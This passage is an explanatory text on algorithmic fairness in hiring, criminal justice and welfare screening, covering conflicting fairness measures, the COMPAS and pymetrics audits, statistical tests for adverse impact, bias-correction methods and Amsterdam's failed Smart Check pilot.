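If the true positive rate can differ between groups, the employer can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but still not all three measures. For example, it could select 300 people from each group, including 240 suitable applicants in each. It would then have selected 80% of B's suitable applicants but only 48% of A's.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related theorem about scores. They set three conditions:

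- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even with equal base rates, they may not all hold, because a tool can still be less accurate for one group. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including judgment by a panel of human experts.

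Allowing small gaps between groups on every measure does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that all three conditions can be approximately satisfied only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Relaxing a single measure is more useful. In Chouldechova's analysis of COMPAS, letting precision differ between groups by even a few percentage points allowed a wide range of possible error rates.

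### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and it counted anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
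| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the error rates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalysed the data and rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the tool had predictive parity. The Washington Post (2016) traced the dispute to a disagreement about what fairness means. It also noted that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had cited the controversy when it upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

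Both sides had their arithmetic right. Putting the unrounded figures into Chouldechova's identity returns the false positive rates of 45% and 23%. Because the base rates were so different and the precision was so similar, at least one of the error rates had to differ between the groups. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance when she counted only scores above 7, as preferred by some critics who thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low. Criminal history did not fully explain the imbalance. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

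Equalising the error rates would have created other problems. If COMPAS had matched its existing precision for white defendants when assessing Black defendants, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. If it had instead given Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants, about 70% of the Black defendants it flagged would have reoffended, against 59% of the white ones. White defendants could then have complained that the tool flagged them on weaker evidence.

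Which complaint should count for more depends on what the court does with the score. If a high score can keep someone in jail, ProPublica's measure is closer to the harm, and explaining the mistake by base rates does not reduce the harm to a person who would not have reoffended. If a high score leads to an offer of help, a false positive does the defendant little harm and may even benefit them.

Both analyses also used arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people in the data who seem not to have reoffended probably did. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the base rates are wrong, and so are the error rates and precision that each side quoted.

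### Whether fairness requires any of these measures

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he surveys eleven and rejects all but calibration within groups. His argument uses people in two rooms instead of people of two races. In one version, everyone holds a coin, and a predictor knows each coin's exact chance of landing heads. In room A, half the coins have an 80% chance and half a 20% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. The predictor gives each person their coin's true chance as a score and predicts heads whenever the score exceeds 50%.

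Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor's expected true positive rate and precision are both 80% in room A and 60% in room B, and its expected false positive rates are 20% and 40%. This violates equalized odds and predictive parity, and moving a few people between rooms would violate demographic parity too. But the predictor used the best possible information about every person and ignored which room they were in. If nobody has been wronged, these criteria cannot be necessary for fairness. The example does not rule out calibration, which Hedden thinks fairness requires, because a score that meant different things in different rooms would treat people differently because of their room.

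Some critics reply that the rooms in the coin case are a poor stand-in for races. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that when a model is less accurate for a group because of past injustice, using it reinforces that injustice. This gives people a reason to object that is absent from the coin case. David Grant adds that disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would certainly repay a loan may be unable to prove it. Lily Hu criticizes calibration itself, because everyone belongs to many groups at once and no imperfect score is calibrated for all of them. A score that "means the same" for men and women may not mean the same for older and younger women.

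Deborah Hellman takes a middle position. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups and treats a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because base rates also affect the ratio.

Hellman's approach seems the most useful for anyone running a real system. The coin case shows that a gap in error rates does not prove unfairness, but it assumes a predictor based on everyone's true chances, which no employer or court has. When information is poor, a gap may mean that it is worse for one group, which is worth investigating. Calibration alone also offers very little protection. If the base rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B, an employer could score every applicant from A at 0.5 and every applicant from B at 0.3. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group, even though they depend only on group membership.

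### Judging where a system leads

All of these measures describe a single batch of decisions. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks object to making fairness in one batch the goal, because decisions change the people and institutions that later decisions depend on. They cite a model of lending in which borrowers' credit scores fall when they default. Depending on the model's parameters, meeting a fairness criterion today can leave the protected group better off, unchanged, or worse off one step later.

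They also describe an experiment with real computer science admissions data. A model trained to satisfy demographic parity, without applicants' sex as an input, favoured subfields that already had more women. This hurt women applying to the most male-dominated subfields and gave every applicant a reason to misreport their interests. In a simulated job market where only some employers adopted demographic parity, some versions of the policy drew disadvantaged applicants to those employers and advantaged applicants to the rest, which segregated the workforce.

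Fazelpour and colleagues conclude that people should judge the whole path a policy sets a society on, including how long it takes, who is harmed along the way and whether it still works if others do not cooperate. Some conflicts between fairness measures may fade over time. In one model of the labour market, a temporary policy that took group membership into account led to a stable state that employers could maintain after the policy ended.

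Schwöbel and Remmers propose a procedure based on a similar view, which is to state the ethical goal in ordinary words, choose a formula that approximates it, and then model the effects of each policy. Their example is the quotas that several European countries have set for women on company boards, typically 30% to 40%. A quota can produce the required share immediately, but if companies can never drop it because the pool of qualified women stays the same, the underlying inequality remains. A better target is balance that lasts after the quota ends. A country might use that target to compare quotas with other policies, such as childcare or a rule that employers nominate a man and a woman for each post.

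A policy's effects are hard to predict. The political theorist Jon Elster doubts that anyone can foresee them well enough to design for them, and would judge the decision procedure instead. Fazelpour and colleagues accept much of this, and recommend choosing policies that work under a wide range of conditions and revising them as evidence comes in. People who share an ideal may still disagree about a policy's path because, as Card and Smith observe in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020), they can differ over how likely its effects are and how much the distant future should count.

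The lending model is good evidence that a static target can backfire, but a bank could not use it to predict which of the three outcomes will occur. An organisation still needs a measure it can calculate now. The criticism is a reason to write down what the organisation expects that measure to achieve, and to treat a matching table as provisional, especially since base rates can change.

### The questions that settle a choice

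The choice of measure should start with whom each type of error harms. When selection leads to an investigation or detention, errors harm people who are wrongly selected, so false positive rates should carry the most weight. Amsterdam faced such a choice with a tool for selecting welfare applications to investigate. When selection brings extra medical care, errors harm people who need the care and do not get it, so the true positive rate matters more. The same error can also harm one group more than another. Bail set too high is harder on a defendant with no savings, and the philosopher Robert Long argues that a fair threshold should take such differences into account. Title VII bars US employers from setting different thresholds by race or sex.

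Equalized odds and predictive parity are reliable only if the label is, as the care-management system showed. An organisation that doubts its label should find a better one before comparing error rates. Until then, selection rates are safer to compare, though making equal rates the goal means assuming that the groups really are alike.

If a difference in base rates reflects past injustice, accuracy is a weaker defence of unequal results, and an organisation has a stronger reason to move towards demographic parity. This holds only where selection helps the people selected. An interview benefits a capable applicant even if someone else gets the job, but a loan that a borrower cannot repay damages their credit record. For loans, Weerts and colleagues suggest that past injustice could instead justify equalized odds, reached through a more lenient policy for the group that suffered the injustice.

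## Measuring a system's decisions

An organisation that has chosen a measure of fairness usually checks whether its system meets it through an audit, a documented test of the system's design or decisions against a stated criterion. Two careful audits of the same company's systems can reach opposite verdicts, because much depends on choices the auditors make before they look at any data. This happened to pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. Outside researchers inspected its software in 2020 and concluded that it passed. In 2026 other researchers published an analysis of the company's real recommendations and found adverse impact in dozens of jobs.

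### The steps of an audit

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, lists seven stages of an AI audit. They start with discovering that a system exists and whom it might harm, and end with publishing the results and pressing for change. The test itself comes in between, and for a decision system it has seven steps:

1. Choose the decision to test. "Recommended for interview" and "hired" are different decisions and can have different gaps.
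2. Choose the groups to compare, including any combinations such as Black women.
3. Choose the unit of analysis, which could be one job, one employer or all the customers of one vendor.
4. Choose the measure, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate.
5. Set the permitted gap. An auditor who does this after seeing the results can pick a gap that the system happens to meet.
6. Collect the system's outcomes and the group each person belongs to.
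7. Calculate the gap and test whether chance could explain it.

The outcomes should come from the system as people actually use it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute over Amazon's face recognition software. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when it recommended 99% for public safety work. The testers replied that 80% was the default setting, so many customers were probably using it.

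Some exclusions happen before there are any selection rates to compare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses an outside company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared at any stage. A group with no candidates has no selection rate, so an audit that only compared selection rates would have missed this. The agency could not fully investigate the software because it lacked key information about how the matching worked.

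### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

US employment practice has a standard version of the last three choices. It compares selection rates using the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate, s, by that of the most selected group, s*:

impact ratio = s / s*

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is large enough to matter in practice. This is demographic parity with a permitted gap.

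A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially in a small group. The two-proportion z-test checks for this. If n and n* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, the test first calculates their combined selection rate, p:

p = (s × n + s* × n*) / (n + n*)

It then divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in samples of that size:

z = (s* − s) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/n*)]

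If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96.

The tool with equalized odds in the previous section selected 500 of 1,000 people from group A and 380 of 1,000 from group B. Its impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, and z is 5.4, so it shows adverse impact despite having equal error rates. With only 50 applicants from each group, 25 and 19 selections would give the same ratio, but z would fall to 1.2 and chance could easily explain the gap. With 10,000 applicants from each group, selection rates of 52% and 50% give a z of 2.8, which is statistically significant, but the ratio of 0.96 is well above the four-fifths threshold.

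TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2–1 vote on 8 December 2026 to drop the rule, though disparate-impact liability under Title VII remains.

### Three kinds of evidence

Auditors can inspect a system's code and training, submit matched fictitious applications to it, or analyse records of its real decisions. These methods measure different things, so a good result from one is weak evidence that the others would also give good results.

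| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code and training | Whether the developer's safeguards exist and work as described, and whether a protected trait is an input | How the system treats the people who later apply |
| Matched fictitious applicants | Whether a signal of race or sex changes the response | Gaps that come from real differences between applicants, or from stages that fictitious applicants never reach |
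| Records of real decisions | The gap that real applicants faced | What caused the gap, or whether the rejected applicants were suitable |

Matched testing is much older than the software. Civic groups and researchers in the United States used audit studies to document discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s, and large in-person tests of housing discrimination followed in the 1970s. In a well-known later study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the names to suggest Black or white applicants. Researchers control what differs between the résumés, so they can attribute a difference in responses to the name. But they cannot be sure that employers infer only race from the name, because it may also suggest social class.

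Because these tests give every pair equal qualifications, they remove most of the differences through which a neutral rule could disadvantage a group. This makes them much better at detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact. They also usually cover only one stage of the decision process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

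A test that finds no gap needs extra checks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a study of 30,384 résumé evaluations that found almost no effect of race or gender under its main conditions, though small effects appeared with some combinations of model and context. The study included positive controls, which change something that ought to affect the score and check that it does. It also used equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a gap because the sample is small, whereas an equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a gap larger than a stated size.

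### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics builds a separate model for each client. It asks 50 to 100 of the client's best employees in a role to play a set of games, most of which come from psychological experiments, and trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of past players. Applicants then play the same games, and the model recommends those who resemble the employees.

In a company paper, pymetrics (2023) claims to "proactively debias" every algorithm and compares auditing an AI to safety-testing a new car before anyone drives it. The company tested its models on a separate set of past players who had reported their race and gender, typically more than 10,000 people with equal proportions from each group. It searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias. By its own account, it released a model only if the impact ratio was at least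 0.8 at both the 50th and the 70th percentile of scores.

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether pymetrics did what it said it did. The company paid for the work through a grant to their university, but it paid in full before receiving any findings and did not know which tests to expect. Four of its employees are co-authors of the paper, although the auditors state that the company did not materially write or alter the methods or results. The auditors examined code from seven completed client projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random, and the full data from one of them.

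The code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client and supplied manipulated employee data, but they could not get a biased model past the test without the software flagging it. One weakness was that the software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the test and releasing a model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

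They also looked at how pymetrics handled missing game results, which were more common in some groups than in others. The company filled the gaps with the median for all players, even though groups often played differently. Other methods of filling them did not substantially change the impact ratios.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, with several qualifications. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender. They did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use or whether the games predict performance at work. They could not directly confirm that the past players in the test set resembled the people who would apply for any given job. The audit is good evidence that the company's standard process produced models that met the four-fifths rule on the company's own test data, but it did not measure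 how the models treated applicants.

### Real recommendations, one job at a time

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records covered 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and a lower score as a rejection, because each position received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at applications the system had not recommended.

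Across all positions, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8. The company's researchers had earlier reached a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
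| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were about a tenth of those tested, but they received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly gives the share of applications, 26%, as the share of applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from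 Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The choice of groups also changes the figures. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact, even though their pooled selection rate of 53.0% was slightly higher than that of Black applicants overall. Part of the increase probably comes from the method, since splitting each race by gender creates more groups, and the most selected of them is likely to have a higher rate.

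### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for each.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67, against A |
| Finance job | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67, against B |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled selection rates are equal. Favoring B for warehouse jobs does not help a person from B who wants to work in finance.

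Pooling can hide a gap in one job even when no other job has a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for five jobs with applicant pools of the same size. It selects 50% of both groups for four of the jobs, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B for the fifth. The pooled rates are 50% and 46%, a ratio of 0.92, although the ratio for the fifth job is 0.6. Such dilution may explain more of the pymetrics result than cancellation between opposite gaps does, because very few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

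Pooling decisions across jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% from each group for another. If 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A apply for the first job, 800 of 1,000 from group B apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, the pooled acceptance rates are 52% for A and 28% for B.

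The right unit of measurement depends on who makes the decision. US guidelines judge discrimination job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that an audit of a vendor should do the same. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the gaps. The only exception was architecture and engineering, where the impact ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, with no more than ten testable positions for either group. New York City's guidance for its hiring-audit law does not distinguish between pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

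### Testing hundreds of positions at once

Testing each position separately can produce false alarms. If an auditor tested 772 positions that had no real gaps, about 5% of them, or 39, would still show a statistically significant gap in one direction or the other. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

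The correction uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts it and every smaller one as significant. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20, the first three count as significant. The fourth does not, although it would have passed as a single test at the 5% level.

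Without the correction, 136 positions rather than 82 showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The lower number is the safer estimate of how widespread the problem was. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the higher number may matter just as much to an employer, because a regulator can investigate a single position without considering the other 771.

### Missing data on race

About 60% of applicants in the records had not reported their race, although pymetrics had told the earlier auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and applicants could decline to answer.

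The researchers did not try to guess anyone's race, and they had no names to guess from. They expect their counts to understate the total adverse impact, because some affected applicants are missing from the positions they tested and they could not test the other 974 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. This argument is sound for the counts, but the percentages are less certain. The true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.62% if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't, or if employers that collect the data differ from the rest.

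### Why the two results differ

The later study does not show that the auditors were wrong in 2020. They tested whether pymetrics's process produced models that met the rule on a balanced set of past players. The applicants for a particular job are a different set of people, and a model can have a ratio above 0.8 on one set and below it on the other.

The study calculated one result per position from records covering up to four years. It did not compare a model's early decisions with its later ones, so it does not show whether the models were fair at first and became unfair later. Some may have had adverse impact from their first day of use because the test set was a poor match for the applicants. Others may have developed it later as different people applied. pymetrics also customised its tests for some clients, and the auditors' conclusions did not cover those models. To tell these explanations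 apart, researchers would need each model's test results at release and its recommendations by date.

The cause of the gaps is also unclear. The games contain no names or résumés, but how people play them could be a proxy for race. The gaps could also come from the label, since each model learned to find people who resembled employees the client had already hired and rated highly. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and did not know how well the models predicted job performance.

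For the same reason, the study does not establish that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact is only the first step in a disparate-impact claim, and the researchers could not tell whether the models served a business need or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They also did not see whom employers hired. Their results come from one vendor's games and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

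### Rejection by every employer

Tracking the same applicants across employers can reveal a harm that no single employer's audit would find. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each application had been rejected independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of these people would have received no recommendations.

Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. They calculated how often randomly chosen applicants, a different one for each position, would all be rejected. For every number of applications they examined, individual applicants were rejected by all the positions they applied to more often than this. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected by all ten, whereas the figure for four applications covers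 more than 35,000 people.

Using the same vendor can link employers' decisions in two ways. Employers sometimes shared a model, and 42 models served positions at more than one company. More often, the models were different but used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. One poor set of results could therefore affect all of an applicant's applications to pymetrics clients during that period.

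Some applicants could have been rejected repeatedly because several employers independently and correctly judged them to be weak. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment were consistent with independent decisions, but the résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for employers to agree about. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

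The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a sample of past applicants on 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply to only a few jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of positions, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

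### Results that only look fair

A system can pass a fairness test because it makes poor decisions. A tool that gave every résumé the same score, or picked applicants at random, would have no gap between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms for this problem. The first experiment compared matched fictitious résumés that signalled different races and genders, and found bias that varied with the platform, the role and the combination of traits. The second gave the platforms résumés that did not fit the job or that used keywords to manipulate the result. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased in the first could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant.

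Unstable scores can also make bias harder to measure. Webster cites an audit of two commercial tools that predict personality, in which scores changed substantially with details such as the résumé's file format. If a tool gives the same person different scores on different days, this noise may create a gap between groups or hide one. An auditor should therefore submit some applications twice, and include some that are plainly unsuitable, before interpreting comparisons between groups.

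Faulty labels can make a biased tool look fair, even if it is capable and stable. Suppose a tool perfectly predicted the ratings of the managers who undervalued group B. Its true positive rate would be 100% for both groups when measured against those ratings, but only 60% for B when measured against actual suitability. Webster describes a similar result from real data on age discrimination in hiring. Sariola and colleagues found that classifiers produced by equalising base rates across groups seemed unbiased until they corrected the labels in the test data, which revealed a gap of 10%.

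## Correcting a biased system and testing the correction

When an audit finds a gap that an organisation cannot accept, developers can intervene in three places: the training data, the objective that training optimises, and the thresholds that turn scores into decisions. Most corrections treat the label as true, so if the label is faulty, developers should replace it first, as the manufacturer of the care-management system did.

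### Changing the training data

Reweighting, a method that Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, makes some training records count more than others. The weight of a record depends on its group and its label:

weight = (group's share of all records × label's share of all records) / share of records with both

In the earlier example, managers gave good ratings to 500 of 1,000 people from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. Overall, 40% of people got good ratings, so if ratings were unrelated to group, each group would have 400.

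| Records | Actual number | Number if unrelated to group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good rating | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| A, poor rating | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |
| B, good rating | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |
| B, poor rating | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |

The weights also remove the proxy's effect in that example. After reweighting, a model given only an applicant's district predicts a 40% chance of a good rating in both the North and the South.

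However, the weights do not correct any labels, so the 200 suitable people from B whom managers underrated are still labeled unsuitable. If managers had mostly marked down people with foreign degrees, the reweighted model could still learn to reject people with those degrees. If the base rates do differ between groups, reweighting trains the model on false base rates and makes it less accurate. Developers also need to know each person's group in the training data, which many applicants decline to report.

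The finished system scores everyone with the same formula and does not need to know their group, which avoids the most obvious legal objection. But a US employer would still have used race or sex to choose the weights, with the aim of changing the results, and a rejected applicant could cite *Ricci* against the employer.

### Changing the training objective

Training normally looks for the model with the least prediction error. Developers can instead minimise the error plus a penalty for the gap between groups:

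error + λ × gap

Suppose training minimises a model's error plus λ times the gap between groups. One model has an error of 20% and a gap of 15 percentage points, and another has an error of 22% and a gap of 3 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.215 and 0.223, so training selects the first. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.275 and 0.235, so it selects the second. Somebody has to choose λ, and so decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Another version of this method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the second is right.

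Both versions require control of the training process, which an employer that buys its software seldom has. They can also satisfy the formula in ways nobody wanted. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report that Hilde Weerts wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. If the constraint is to select equal numbers of men and women, Weerts objects, there are "a billion ways to achieve that", many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting equal numbers. Meeting the constraint does not settle the legal question either, because the data do not show whether the employer had a justification for the difference or which population it should have used for the comparison.

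### Changing the thresholds

Developers can leave the model unchanged and give each group its own cutoff, a method Hardt and colleagues developed for equalized odds. It works on any system that produces scores, including one that an employer rents. Lowering the cutoff for group B raises both B's true positive rate and its false positive rate, so matching both to A's usually requires some randomness near the cutoff. Two people from the same group with the same score can then get different decisions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports this effect, which Narla noticed when identical runs of a standard tool gave different results until he fixed its random seed.

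Setting a separate cutoff for each group requires the system to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision. This method also has the clearest legal problem, because Title VII bans separate cutoffs. US employers can still raise or lower the cutoff, as long as it is the same for everyone.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to correct a system before relying on it. The city's caseworkers decide which welfare applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can then demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, find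 more real errors and avoid bias.

Amsterdam gave the code and test results for Smart Check to journalists, who analysed them in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

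The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model had therefore learned mostly from people who had already aroused suspicion. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because calculating it requires investigating only the people whom the model flags. But it differs from the false positive rate, because it also depends on the base rate:

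share of group wrongly flagged = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The first model gave these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70% and those base rates had stayed the same, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. The city would have met its own criterion, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to be investigated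 than their Dutch counterparts.

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked its flags without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

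The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, as in the example above. Among investigation-worthy cases they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among the other cases they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups in the share of people wrongly flagged almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as expected from the conflict between fairness measures. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that gap, which the city had not tested for, also grew.

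In its national Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already asked the city to stop. The council considered the model disproportionate, given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that balancing the model across nationalities could still leave it biased against, for example, migrant women.

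In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

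### Why the correction failed

A threshold set too low probably explains the extra investigations. A model trained on data in which most people are investigation-worthy gives too many people high scores when it is used on a population in which few are. Lighthouse Reports judged that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The threshold may also have contributed to the reversal, because a model can wrongly flag equal shares of two groups at one threshold and unequal shares at another.

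The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from those of 2021 and 2022. Weights that balance the errors in one population can overcorrect in another. This seems the best explanation for the reversal between nationalities, though nobody has shown that it is correct. It explains the reversal between men and women less well, since the city never reweighted by gender.

The investigators may also have been part of the problem. Both the pilot model and the caseworkers before it seemed to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often, and in both cases investigators decided which flags were wrong. If they cleared people from those groups more readily, any screening method would seem to flag those groups wrongly too often. But investigators also judged the first model's flags, which showed the opposite pattern, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

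Chance is hard to rule out. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 98 women, and the z-test from the previous section would give 1.4, which is not significant. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the gap would still be 22%, but z would be 2.1, just past the usual limit for significance.

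The evidence has other weaknesses. European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only the totals. It could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report. Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August and describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening. The Algorithm Register lists April to July, and Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. If no caseworker screened the applications separately, nobody can compare the model with the caseworkers on the same people.

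### Threshold corrections in eight domains

Narla tested one threshold correction much more widely. He applied ThresholdOptimizer, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, to models for criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and education, and to a benchmark collection. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Each evaluation included two or three types of model, making 21 combinations of evaluation and model type. The correction aimed at demographic parity, with a target gap of less than 10 percentage points between the selection rates of the most and least selected groups, a common research convention.

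| Gap before correction | Combinations | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
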